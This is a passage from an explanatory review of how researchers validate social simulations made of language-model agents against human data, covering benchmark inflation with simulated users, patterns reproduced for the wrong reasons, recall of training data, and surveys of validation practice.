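| Gossip | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Gossip and exclusion | 42.9 | 35.8 |

The three conditions rank in the same order among the agents as among people. But gossip added 18 points among the agents and 12 among people, while exclusion added 5 among the agents and 13 among people. A group using the simulation to choose between the two measures would wrongly conclude that gossip helps more.

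This first stage is a form of calibration, because Cross and colleagues added prompts until the agents showed the known results. Some of the prompts come close to describing those results. For example, the strategy prompt tells agents to maximise their own earnings selfishly and asks whether they should cooperate more or less as the rounds go on, and it helped reproduce the finding that contributions fall over time in the basic game. It is a better sign that agents given this prompt, which Cross and colleagues added for the second study, still reproduced both main findings of the first.

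In the second stage, Cross and colleagues made two predictions. When punishment was private, so that nobody could earn a reputation from it, the share of agents who punished fell from 64.8% to 48.9%. They attribute the drop to concern for reputation and the remaining punishment to a real wish to enforce fairness. But each agent's profile stated how cooperative it was, so the amount of private punishment may mainly reflect how the modellers wrote the profiles.

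The other prediction is that letting groups talk before each round raises contributions from 35.8 to 38.2 points. The same agents underestimated the effect of exclusion by 7.7 points, which is much larger than this predicted gain of 2.4 points.

The second stage is the valuable part of the protocol, because nobody can tune agents to results that don't exist yet. Cross and colleagues have not yet tested the predictions by running the new conditions with people.

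### Simulated customers and real ones

In the benchmark τ-bench, an AI agent serves customers of an airline or an online shop, and a language model plays the customer. The agent succeeds if the company's database ends up in the correct state. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran the benchmark with 451 people as the customers and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The participants covered all 165 tasks three times, with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

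The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, so it overstates the typical gap, but the agent still succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. With 495 human conversations, the standard error of the human figure is about 2 points, so chance can't explain a 14-point gap.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode". About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their messages, and GPT-4o in 49%. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number, one person returning an air purifier typed only the name and postcode, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and took three turns.

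Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour had the opposite effect and pushed the agent's success below the human level. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions. One model sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make the messages more human, but the overall result got worse. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, and tested it on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people on those tasks. But the average gap in the agent's success, calculated separately for easier and harder tasks, grew from 18 to 29 points. The test is small, but an evaluator who checked only politeness would have chosen the simulator with the larger gap in success.

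Companies often use a benchmark like this to choose between two agents, and an inflated success rate may not affect that choice. If simulated customers add 14 points to every agent's score, the best agent still ranks first. But suppose agent A succeeds with 64% of people and agent B with 60%, and B is especially good with customers who explain everything at once. B might then score higher with simulated customers. The human participants used only one agent, so the study can't show how often this happens. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a small part of the benchmark with each agent to check the ranking.

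Errors can also offset each other in an average, as a second human test of τ-bench shows. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks on which GPT-4o, serving simulated customers, had succeeded 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the time. There were three tasks at each level, so its average was 50%. With American participants, its average was 45.2%, only about 5 points lower, but the typical gap at a given level was 15 points. GPT-4o succeeded with people 31% of the time on the tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and only 39% of the time on those where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

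Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues selected them. They ran each task five times, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about a third of the time. New runs with simulated customers would probably have produced some successes too.

The agent's success rate also differed between groups of human customers. It succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with white participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. The typical gap between simulated and human results was 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second. If Seshadri and colleagues had validated the simulator only on the first group, it would have looked considerably more accurate than it is for the second.

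### Limits of human experiments as a reference

Each REFLEX task relies on the direction of the effect in a single study, and some published effects don't appear again when the study is repeated. When Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, 13 showed a significant effect in the original direction, and the effects were on average about half as large as the originals. So when a simulator doesn't reproduce the result of a famous experiment, the original result may be wrong. Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing effects that several independent teams have found.

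The simulated experiments are often much smaller than the real ones. REFLEX includes a well-known study of how popularity affects which songs people download. The original had about 14,000 participants, but REFLEX runs it with eight agents. Eight people might not show the effect either, so somebody would have to run the small version with people to find out whether a mismatch is due to the agents or the reduced size.

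Having few simulated runs also makes the results less certain. Zheng and colleagues changed the participants five times for each model but kept the environment's random seed fixed, so the scores may depend on the networks and puzzles generated from that seed. A study of a single experiment can include more repetition. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) describes 2,400 games based on a human experiment on group search, with eight networks, 20 repetitions of each combination and a baseline of players who guess at random.

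Most of these tests check only the direction of an effect. REFLEX counts any difference above one ten-billionth as an effect, so a simulator in which the new ranking cut hostile replies from 12% to 11.99% would get full marks even if the real figure fell to 9%. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) sets a somewhat higher standard by applying the same statistical analysis to the simulated participants as to the human ones. But a statistically significant effect in the simulation can still be far too small or too large. If the new ranking reduces the forum's traffic, its owners need to know whether it will remove a quarter of the hostile replies or one in a thousand.

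## Reproducing a pattern for the wrong reason

Different mechanisms can produce the same system-level pattern, which scientists call equifinality. A simulator can therefore match a held-out pattern closely, in run after run, without reproducing the real process behind it. This matters most when someone uses the simulator to predict what would happen if part of the system changed, because the simulated and real processes may respond differently.

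### Efficient markets with random traders

The classic example is *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993). Programs that bid at random traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers can all announce prices. Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the total gain from trade as a share of the largest possible gain. Efficiency came close to 100%, and LiCalzi and colleagues (2011) note that markets of human traders reach similar levels.

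A small example shows how little intelligence this takes. Suppose three buyers value an item at 10, 8 and 5, and three sellers have costs of 2, 4 and 7. The best outcome is for the first two buyers to trade with the first two sellers, for a total gain of 18 − 6 = 12. If nobody trades at a loss and trading continues until no profitable trade remains, either those four trade among themselves and gain 12, or all six trade and gain 23 − 13 = 10. Efficiency therefore can't fall below 10/12, or about 83%, however the traders choose their partners.

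Since the auction's structure produces most of the efficiency, an evaluator who tested a simulated auction on efficiency alone would pass almost any traders.

Changing the rules of the market is more informative. *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) studies price limits that should make no difference, such as a ceiling above the price at which supply equals demand. In laboratory experiments, these limits affect the outcome. Random bidders reproduce many of the effects, but not all. The effects they miss would make better reference patterns for a simulator whose traders are supposed to think.

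### Three sources of a match

With LLM agents, a match can come from three sources. Suppose a simulated forum has the right Gini coefficient for comments per user:

- **Recall.** The language model's training data described how unequally people participate online, and the agents act out that description.
- **Obedience.** The modellers' profiles tell most agents to post rarely and a few to post constantly.
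- **Interaction.** Agents who get replies come back and write more, so small early differences grow.

If the owners introduce a ranking that spreads replies more evenly, participation should become more equal in a simulated forum that works by interaction but hardly change in one that works by recall or obedience. The owners can't determine which kind they have from the Gini coefficient under the old ranking, and a simulator may also combine all three mechanisms.

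### A dispute about recall

A dispute over one experiment shows that recall of training data is hard to rule out. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend their study of LLM agents playing a naming game in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. In each round, two randomly paired agents each pick a name from a list, such as F or J. Both gain 100 points if they pick the same name and lose 50 if they don't. Agents see only their own past rounds, yet the whole population eventually settles on one name.

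In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) suspect that the agents were repeating what researchers have written about such games. They described the game to 14 language models, ten times each, and asked what theory it resembled, what to do after a success and how it would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also point out that after a match, the program deletes all other names from both agents' lists. This makes later matches more likely whatever the language model does.

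Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that the models misunderstood the situation. When they asked several models whether the game involved one opponent or a population, the models always answered one opponent. Sticking with the first name that works is a good strategy against one opponent, but if every pair in a population did so, different pairs would settle on different names and the population would never agree.

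They also cite results that a memorised script would not explain. Small groups of agents committed to a different name could overturn an established one. Populations of Llama 3.1 70B agents sometimes switched from an agreed name to another without any such group. Populations also favoured certain names even when agents tested alone had no preference.

These results make it unlikely that the agents recited the whole outcome, although they may still have recalled the rule each one followed, which was to repeat what worked. Agreement on a name is a poor test of LLM agents because simple rule-based agents reach it too. The favoured names are better evidence that interaction matters, but they differ from one language model to another, so they are weak evidence about people.

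The risk that a model reproduces a pattern by recalling published results depends on the game. In informal tests in early 2024, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Most models' answers cited the published literature as the basis for their choices.

### What happened when researchers removed the hints

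*The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for recall and obedience across the field. The study gave five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the instructions from 34 published simulations and asked what each experiment was about. In 47.6% of cases, the model both named the phenomenon and explained how it works.

PIMMUR stands for six principles: profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. Agents should differ from each other, respond to what other agents do, and remember it. Prompts should not push them towards the expected result or reveal the hypothesis, and researchers should compare the outcome with human data. Only three of the 34 simulations followed all six principles. The Voat simulation did better than most and failed only on memory.

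Zhou and colleagues then reran five of the experiments with fewer hints.

| Experiment | Original prompt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news spreading | Told agents to show confirmation bias | Removed the instruction | Believers fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Stated who liked whom | Agents had to work it out from conversation | Balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
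| Passing a message along a chain | Asked agents to be as accurate as possible | Removed the request | The message lost its meaning faster |
| Following the crowd | Stated how many others chose each answer | Agents learned this through discussion | Fewer agents changed their answer |
| Growth of a friendship network | Stated how many friends everyone had | Agents formed impressions by talking | A power law fitted better (R² rose from 0.56 to 0.93) |

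The fake news result is the easiest to interpret because the two versions differ only in the instruction. Much of the spread came from agents obeying that instruction. However, the weaker effect isn't necessarily less human, because real people do show confirmation bias.

The friends-and-enemies result is harder to interpret. A group counts as balanced if all three members are friends, all three are enemies, or two friends share an enemy. When the prompt stated the relationships, agents often cited the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory in their reasoning, which is strong evidence of recall. When the changes were tested separately, adding interaction made almost no difference, while hiding the experiment's purpose lowered the share of balanced groups by about 26 percentage points.

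But Zhou and colleagues replaced the stated relationships with conversation, which hid the purpose but also made it harder for agents to know who liked whom. Some of the fall may therefore come from misunderstandings. A random baseline would also help, since some groups would be balanced by chance. If all three relationships are mutual and each is friendly or hostile at random, five of the eight possible groups are balanced. The simulated relationships could be one-sided, which should make balance by chance less common.

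Removing hints doesn't always destroy a match. In the friendship network, agents produced a pattern closer to Twitter data when they no longer saw popularity figures.

### Removing interaction and varying the design

An instruction can also be a useful experimental tool. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compares runs of a simulated world with and without one extra sentence in every agent's profile, such as one saying that the agent dislikes being in the minority. Both versions use the same language model, starting conditions and schedule. The researchers record in advance which outcome the sentence should change and in which direction. Across four worlds, 12 of the 23 sentences tested had a clear effect in the predicted direction.

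They also read the logs to find out how each effect arose. One world draws on research into how cooperation spreads from person to person. Some rules there changed contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners gave, so imitation can't explain that part of the effect. In another world, some rules produced more discussion without making the groups' opinions more extreme.

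The forum's owners could run a simpler version of this check by hiding all replies from the agents. If participation is as unequal as before, the replies did not cause the inequality. If the inequality disappears, interaction is necessary to produce it in the simulator, though interaction may work differently among people.

Researchers also disguise the scenario to try to stop the model from relying on recall. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, for example, labelled the choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma green and brown. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that new labels are enough, because a model can recognise a game from its structure. A completely new game would avoid the problem, but researchers would first have to find out how people play it.

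Evaluators can also vary details that shouldn't matter. Ye and colleagues found that changing the layout of a personality description, which had a large effect on GPT-5.2, shifted cooperation in their Prisoner's Dilemma by about 77 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. But changing the layout of the game's history had little effect on GPT-5.2. These differences would have been hard to predict.

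The second simulation had 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation that posted and replied on a network. Changing how often agents were active or how much they remembered made no significant difference. Expanding the feed from 5 to 10 posts raised the share of interactions between agents on the same side from 54% to 57%. Starting with a slightly more like-minded network had a larger effect, raising this share from 46% to 54%.

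Ye and colleagues want researchers to sort the variations into two groups before running them, because not every change in the result counts against the simulator. A prompt's layout has no counterpart in the real world, so a result that depends on it is an artefact. Real networks differ in how like-minded their connections are, so a result that depends on this may hold for some networks and not others.

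In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) randomly varied seven design choices across 595 runs of a simulated social network. The choice of language model affected the results more than any other, including the number of agents and the shape of the network. A news account with heavily biased posts had no measurable effect on opinions, even though it was the best-connected account in the network. The agents may just be harder to sway than people, so this simulator alone can't show that biased news is harmless.

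Even if a pattern appears across different models and prompts, the models may be recalling it from their training data. If they have all learned the same textbook result, changing the model or the wording won't remove the pattern.

### The right ending by the wrong route

A simulation can also reach the right final state through the wrong sequence of events. Lee and Seering (2026), in *SLALOM*, call this the "stopped clock" problem. In their example, a simulated policy reduces toxicity by the expected 20%, but by silencing minority voices rather than by improving the discussion.

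They propose checking the whole path. The simulation must pass through gates, which are ranges of acceptable values at successive stages. A measure called dynamic time warping then compares the simulated series with the real one while allowing either to run faster or slower. It matches up the points of the two series in order, allows a point to be used more than once, and finds the matching with the smallest total gap:

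distance = min Σ |simulated value − real value|

Suppose the share of hostile replies on the real forum fell from 12% to 11%, 10% and then 9% over four months. Simulator A produces 12%, 12%, 11%, 10% and 9%. Its distance from the real series is 0, because it follows the same path one month late. Simulator B produces 12%, 6%, 6% and 9%, and its distance is 8 even though it also ends at 9%. Ignoring the delay makes sense if a simulated round has no fixed length in real time, but is a mistake if the forum's owners want to know how quickly a new ranking works.

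Lee and Seering built their gates from recorded design meetings of 15 four-person teams. They tracked how unequally the members spoke, how varied their ideas were and how closely their language matched. Inequality in speaking, measured by the Gini coefficient, fell from about 0.48 early on to 0.32 later. They then scored three invented teams. One that developed like the real teams had a total distance of 0.049, one that hardly changed had 0.096, and one in which a few speakers took over had 0.480. These examples illustrate how the score works, but because they were invented, they do not show how well the method finds faults in actual simulators.

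Two different mechanisms can produce the same path as well as the same end point. For example, the two simulated forums that differed only in how many people saw each hostile post and how often they replied would have the same average number of replies every month. Lee and Seering therefore go too far when they argue that agents that go through the right phases in the right order are probably capturing the essential dynamics. Matching the path rules out more wrong mechanisms than matching the end point, but it requires frequent measurements of the real system, which social scientists often lack.

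### Changing an input

The most direct test is to change an input and check the simulator's response, since the owners want to know what a change would do. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to simulators that language models wrote for loan applications, a pharmacy, a factory and a computer cluster.

In the loan records, every applicant took exactly one day to complete a form. One program read each applicant's time from the records but used a fixed value of one day for everybody. It reproduced the recorded history perfectly because the time had never varied. But when it was used to predict what would happen if an applicant finished the form in one second, it still used one day, so its prediction was a day late. The mistake also affected the predictions for other applicants waiting for the same staff.

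To catch such errors, Abdul-Muumin and colleagues built Vouch, a tool that decides separately for each question whether to trust a program's answer. It first checks that the program reproduces the recorded history exactly, then runs small tests of the kind of change the question is about. For the loan program, Vouch adds an hour to a different applicant's form. To pass, the program must change that applicant's results but nothing that happened before the form. These checks don't require the correct answer to the original question.

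The main results are for programs written by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each percentage is a share of all 7,056 program-question pairs.

| Check | Answers trusted | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| The program-writing system's own check | 90.0% | 277 |
| Exact match with recorded history | 85.1% | 207 |
| History plus tests aimed at the requested change | 80.1% | 5 |

Only 4.4% of the answers given were wrong, but checking for a match with history removed just a quarter of those wrong answers. The tests also have to fit the question. A version of Vouch that tested randomly chosen kinds of change left 205 wrong answers, almost as many as the history check did.

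Most of the errors had the same cause as the loan mistake. Of the 277 wrong answers, 195 were to questions about changing the probability that a case takes a particular route through the process. These probabilities never varied in the records, so a program could ignore them and still match history. On one such question, six programs repeated the recorded finishing time of 47,253 seconds, when the correct answer was 207,014.

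Vouch is safer, but it also rejected 430 of 6,075 correct answers. Almost all of the benefit came from one of the three systems that generated programs, which accounted for 202 of the 207 errors that passed the history check. When the rules of the process changed to give one group of staff an extra worker, every program failed the history check and Vouch accepted no answers.

A document gave all the rules of the processes these programs simulated, and in the loan and pharmacy cases even the random draws, so Abdul-Muumin and colleagues could calculate the correct answers. Nobody has such a document for the users of a forum. The owners can still test a few things that must be true of any correct simulator. If no agent sees a post, no agent can reply to it. If the owners repeat a run with the same random choices but change the ranking in month five, the first four months must stay the same.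 A simulator that fails these tests has a fault, but one that passes may still have unrealistic agents. To check the size of the simulated response, the owners need to compare it with the response to a real change, such as their earlier ranking change.

### How much does a simulator explain?

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) proposes a scale of how far a simulation goes towards explaining a pattern. Each level adds something that could be wrong. The paper's example is a simulation of political polarisation on social media.

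| Level | What the researchers have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Agents post and reply freely, with no particular pattern to reproduce |
| 1 | A measurable pattern that the simulation produces | The agents' opinions form separate clusters |
| 2 | A hypothesis linking parts of the simulation to real causes | Agents prefer views like their own, and the feed amplifies this |
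| 3 | Evidence for the hypothesis | The agents' views come from survey data, and weakening the feed's amplification reduces polarisation, as earlier studies found |

Level Ω is above these and would require researchers to confirm every mechanism. Zhao and colleagues consider it unreachable because each explanation raises questions about how its parts work.

A simulator that has only matched a pattern is at level 1. Zhao and colleagues quote the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can be used to multiply numbers but don't show how most people multiply. They also warn that evidence about single agents, such as a good memory or believable conversation, doesn't support a claim about what causes polarisation. The scale is crude at the top, as they acknowledge, because level 3 includes both a simulation supported by one relevant survey and one supported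 by years of experiments.

### When the mechanism may not matter

A forecaster could object that a simulator doesn't need the right mechanism as long as its predictions are right, just as a barometer helps predict rain without causing it. Zhao and colleagues accept this when researchers can check the predictions against what happens. If a simulated forum has accurately predicted the number of comments for a year, its owners can reasonably use it to plan next month's server capacity, even if its agents comment for the wrong reasons.

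The argument fails when the owners intervene. Moving a barometer's needle by hand does not change the weather, and the needle then no longer predicts rain. A new ranking may similarly break the links between past and future behaviour. Even without an intervention, a forecast depends on conditions staying roughly as they were.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of an intervention without realistic agents if they have human data to correct the result. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach, which it calls statistical calibration. Suppose a large simulation predicts that the new ranking will cut hostile replies by 5 percentage points. The owners also run a small trial with real users, and the simulation overstates the effect in that trial by 2 points. Their corrected estimate is a cut of 3 points.

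Hullman and colleagues explain that, under explicit assumptions, such estimates are valid, and both cheaper and more precise than those from a human experiment alone. But the protection against unrealistic agents comes from the human data, so the forum's owners would have to try the new ranking on real people first. Because users reply to each other, the owners should also introduce it in whole sections of the forum instead of for scattered individuals.

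## What published simulation studies check

Researchers can publish a simulation without testing it against the real system. Several reviews have examined which checks authors report, and two give detailed counts for simulations with LLM agents.

### Ten years of rule-based models

Heath, Hill and Ciarallo (2009), in *A Survey of Agent-Based Modeling Practices (January 1998 to July 2008)*, examined 279 articles whose authors had built an agent-based model and reported its results. They found most of the articles by searching a large journal collection for "agent-based", and added conference papers, articles from a specialist simulation journal and American military theses. For each article, they recorded whether the modellers had validated the model's assumptions and whether they had validated its output.

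| Validation reported | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Assumptions only | 17% |
| Output only | 19% |
| Both | 35% |

Just over half of the 279 articles therefore reported some check of the output, but most of the checks were informal. Among the articles with any validation, 95% used only methods such as expert opinion or qualitative comparison, which leaves about ten that used a formal statistical test.

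Heath and colleagues consider a model fully validated only if its developers checked both parts. They imagine a simulation of bugs that eat and reproduce, tuned until the bugs' lifespans and birth rates match the performance of a queue. The output would be right, but hardly anyone would accept the bugs as a model of a queue.

Full validation was much more common in ecology (78% of articles) than in social science (28%) or economics (20%). It also became more common over the decade, averaging just under 43% from 2005 to 2008. Readers could rarely repeat the checks, because only 16% of the articles said where to find the complete model.

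### Thirty-five simulations with LLM agents

The most cited figures on LLM simulations come from *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025). Larooij and Törnberg searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, in March 2025, got 209 results, and also checked the references in relevant papers. They kept the 35 papers in which several LLM agents interact and the aim is to reproduce human social behaviour, and one person classified them.

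They report that 15 of the 35 papers relied solely on subjective validation and that 22 used it as their primary method. It is easy to conclude that 22 papers mainly asked whether the agents seemed believable, especially since Larooij and Törnberg's earlier preprint introduces both figures with the word "believability". But their subjective category also includes loose comparisons with well-known social patterns:

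| Kind of check | Main method | Supporting method |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement by people or language models | 12 | 2 |
| Loose comparison with well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 |
| Informal comparison with other models | 1 | 3 |
| Comparison with human data | 12 | 4 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |
| Quantitative comparison with other models | 1 | 2 |

The counts for the main methods add up to 41 because some papers have more than one. Judging believability was a main method in 12 papers, not 22. Of the 15 papers with only subjective checks, ten used only social patterns, three used both patterns and judges, and two used only judges. Larooij and Törnberg elsewhere list one of those two, a study of trust games, among the papers that compared agents with human participants, so the 15 should probably be 14.

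The distinction matters because a comparison with a social pattern can be a system-level test. One of the 35 papers included a check for the friendship paradox, the tendency for people to have fewer friends than their friends do on average. Other comparisons were much vaguer, such as the observation that agents in an epidemic simulation stayed at home, broadly as people did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

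Larooij and Törnberg do not count system-level tests separately, but their tables allow an estimate. In 21 of the 35 papers, the authors set out to reproduce something about a group, such as how news spreads or how a network forms. In 16 of these 21 papers, they loosely compared their results with a known pattern, and in eight they used human data somewhere in their validation. They did at least one of the two in all but one paper. Authors who simulated groups therefore usually examined group behaviour, but most did not compare it with human data. The number who did may be lower than eight, since some may have used human data only to check the wording of posts or individual decisions.

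Larooij and Törnberg conclude that even papers with more objective checks rarely validate their simulations adequately, though they don't report how many do. They want a check to address the simulation's purpose, use human data and cover several runs. Studies often simulate the effect of a platform's algorithm but validate only the style of the posts.

Larooij and Törnberg also found that most papers relied on a single run, which they blame partly on cost. In their example, 100 agents each have 10 interactions per step for 100 steps, and each interaction uses 100 input tokens (word fragments) and 100 output tokens from a language model. At June 2025 prices, one run cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with the more capable GPT-4.1. Testing every combination of ten values for two settings, ten times each, takes 1,000 runs. They put the cost with GPT-4.1 at half a million dollars,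 but 1,000 runs at $100 each cost $100,000.

That is still expensive, and agents with long memories need far more than 100 tokens per decision. But cost is a weak reason for running a small simulation only once, since thirty runs of the example with the same settings would have cost $150 with the cheaper model.

### Averages, variety and sensitivity

Wu and colleagues chose their 21 papers from leading AI conferences and highly cited work, so the sample probably shows the field at its best. Fourteen of the papers compared the simulation with some evidence about people, though two of these used only earlier literature. All 14 compared averages, and Wu and colleagues classify the results as a match in seven, mixed in five and a mismatch in two.

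Only nine papers checked variety. A partly different set of nine asked questions that need a lot of variety, such as questions about tipping points. Four papers in this second set checked both averages and variety, but one of them measured variety only to test the stability of its own simulation.

The papers' claims were more modest than these gaps might suggest. Eighteen of the 21 claimed only to reproduce the general form of a collective pattern. The other three made numerical claims about groups, and all three had human data. But one of them, which presents a social network simulator called S3, was the only paper of the 21 without a sensitivity analysis, which tests whether results hold when prompts, models or settings change.

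Wu and colleagues found at least a partial sensitivity analysis in 20 of 21 papers, whereas Larooij and Törnberg wrote in their preprint that none of the studies included the necessary analysis. Different samples can't fully explain the disagreement, because at least seven papers appear in both reviews. Wu and colleagues found some sensitivity analysis in six of those seven, while Larooij and Törnberg list a check of internal consistency, their category for such tests, in only one.

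This is probably because the reviewers used different standards. Wu and colleagues give partial credit for varying a single factor, such as the language model, and nine of the 20 papers they reviewed varied only one. That is better than no check, but it would not have revealed the effect of prompt layout that Ye and colleagues found.

Taillandier and colleagues did a larger and more recent review. They selected 74 studies from 1,322 records, most of which came from a Scopus search in August 2026. One investigator did the screening. They describe the kinds of validation in use rather than counting them. Their main concern is what they call the micro-to-macro validity gap. Faults in a language model affect how individual agents behave, interactions spread or reinforce the effects, and the simulated society looks plausible without being a valid model of the real one.

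They propose measurements for finding where this happens. One tracks how much agents' opinions or choices converge:

homogenisation = 1 − (variance now / variance at the start)

If the variance of opinions falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. Real groups converge too, so a high value indicates a fault in the simulation only if comparable people would have converged less.

Another proposal is to compare the simulation with a baseline whose agents never interact but make each choice as often as the LLM agents do. If an equivalence test finds that both versions produce the same group pattern, the LLM agents' conversations probably contribute nothing to it. Taillandier and colleagues have not yet tried these measurements on the simulators they reviewed.

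### What the counts leave out

Reviewers can count only what authors report. Modellers may have run a simulation 20 times and described one run, or dropped a comparison to save space, which makes their checking look less thorough than it was. They may also have left out a check because the simulator failed it, which makes the simulator look better than it is.

A simulator may be accurate even if nobody has checked it, or wrong despite passing many checks, so neither the PIMMUR audit nor the other reviews can show whether better-checked simulators are more accurate. To find out, researchers would have to run a sample of published simulators on the same held-out patterns and compare the results with the checks in the original papers, which none of these reviewers did.

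The counts also age quickly. Larooij and Törnberg's search predates most current work, and its 35 papers from before April 2025 are unlikely to represent the field now. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 and got 4,200 results for that year alone, though many of those results won't be simulations. More recent assessments don't include counts, but they are still critical. Li and Tao complain that many authors present a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism, and Dave and colleagues called the field's validation methods "nascent" in October 2026.

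### Benchmarks, narrower claims or neither

Most of these researchers agree that validation is too weak, but they disagree about how to fix it. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls on the field to stop expanding and agree on shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible protocols. The argument is that researchers currently choose their own tests, so nobody can tell whether one simulator is better than another. The rise in full validation that Heath and colleagues found suggests that a field can improve its validation practices, although they did not test what caused the rise.

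Larooij and Törnberg are sceptical of common frameworks because modellers have proposed them for decades, but few people adopted them and some were too loose to make models comparable. Language models add another difficulty because results from one model may not hold for the next. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which Llama 2 was more cooperative than people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while Llama 3 was much more exploitative. Researchers would therefore have to repeat a benchmark whenever they changed models. Open benchmark data could also end up in later models' training data, so part of any benchmark should stay private.

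If agents vary too little, Wu and colleagues would rather researchers claim only general collective patterns, not exact proportions or the paths of individuals. Ye and colleagues want the strictest checks for policy claims, and would also require more checking when a simulation is open-ended or the stakes are high. These rules are easier to adopt than a benchmark because each author can follow them alone. But even a modest claim, such as the direction of an effect, still needs testing, because even the best simulator in the REFLEX benchmark reversed the direction of about one effect in five.

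Another position paper, *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, makes an exception for simulations with an identification strategy, a stated and testable argument for why the simulated result should tell us about people. It distinguishes predicting an outcome from replacing human participants. A model can predict many experimental results well and still be a poor replacement, because a replacement must also capture the process that produces people's behaviour.

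More fundamentally, Larooij and Törnberg question whether LLM agents solve the old problems of agent-based modelling at all. Traditional models could be useful either because they matched detailed data or because, like Schelling's, they were simple enough for anyone to see why the pattern appeared. Simulations with LLM agents risk having neither advantage, because they are hard to match to data and too complicated to explain. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that their best use may be in developing early ideas. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, they identify five challenges that they consider tractable and argue that the method can fulfil its promise if researchers solve them.

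The disagreement is partly about what simulations are for. A sociologist looking for hypotheses can follow Wu and colleagues' advice and lose little, but it wouldn't suit the forum's owners, who need to know how much the new ranking would reduce hostility. A shared benchmark may not include any forum like theirs. Larooij and Törnberg also mention showing that a simulator gives reliable answers in one limited setting. That would suit the owners better, and they could do it with their own records, without waiting for the field to agree on a standard.
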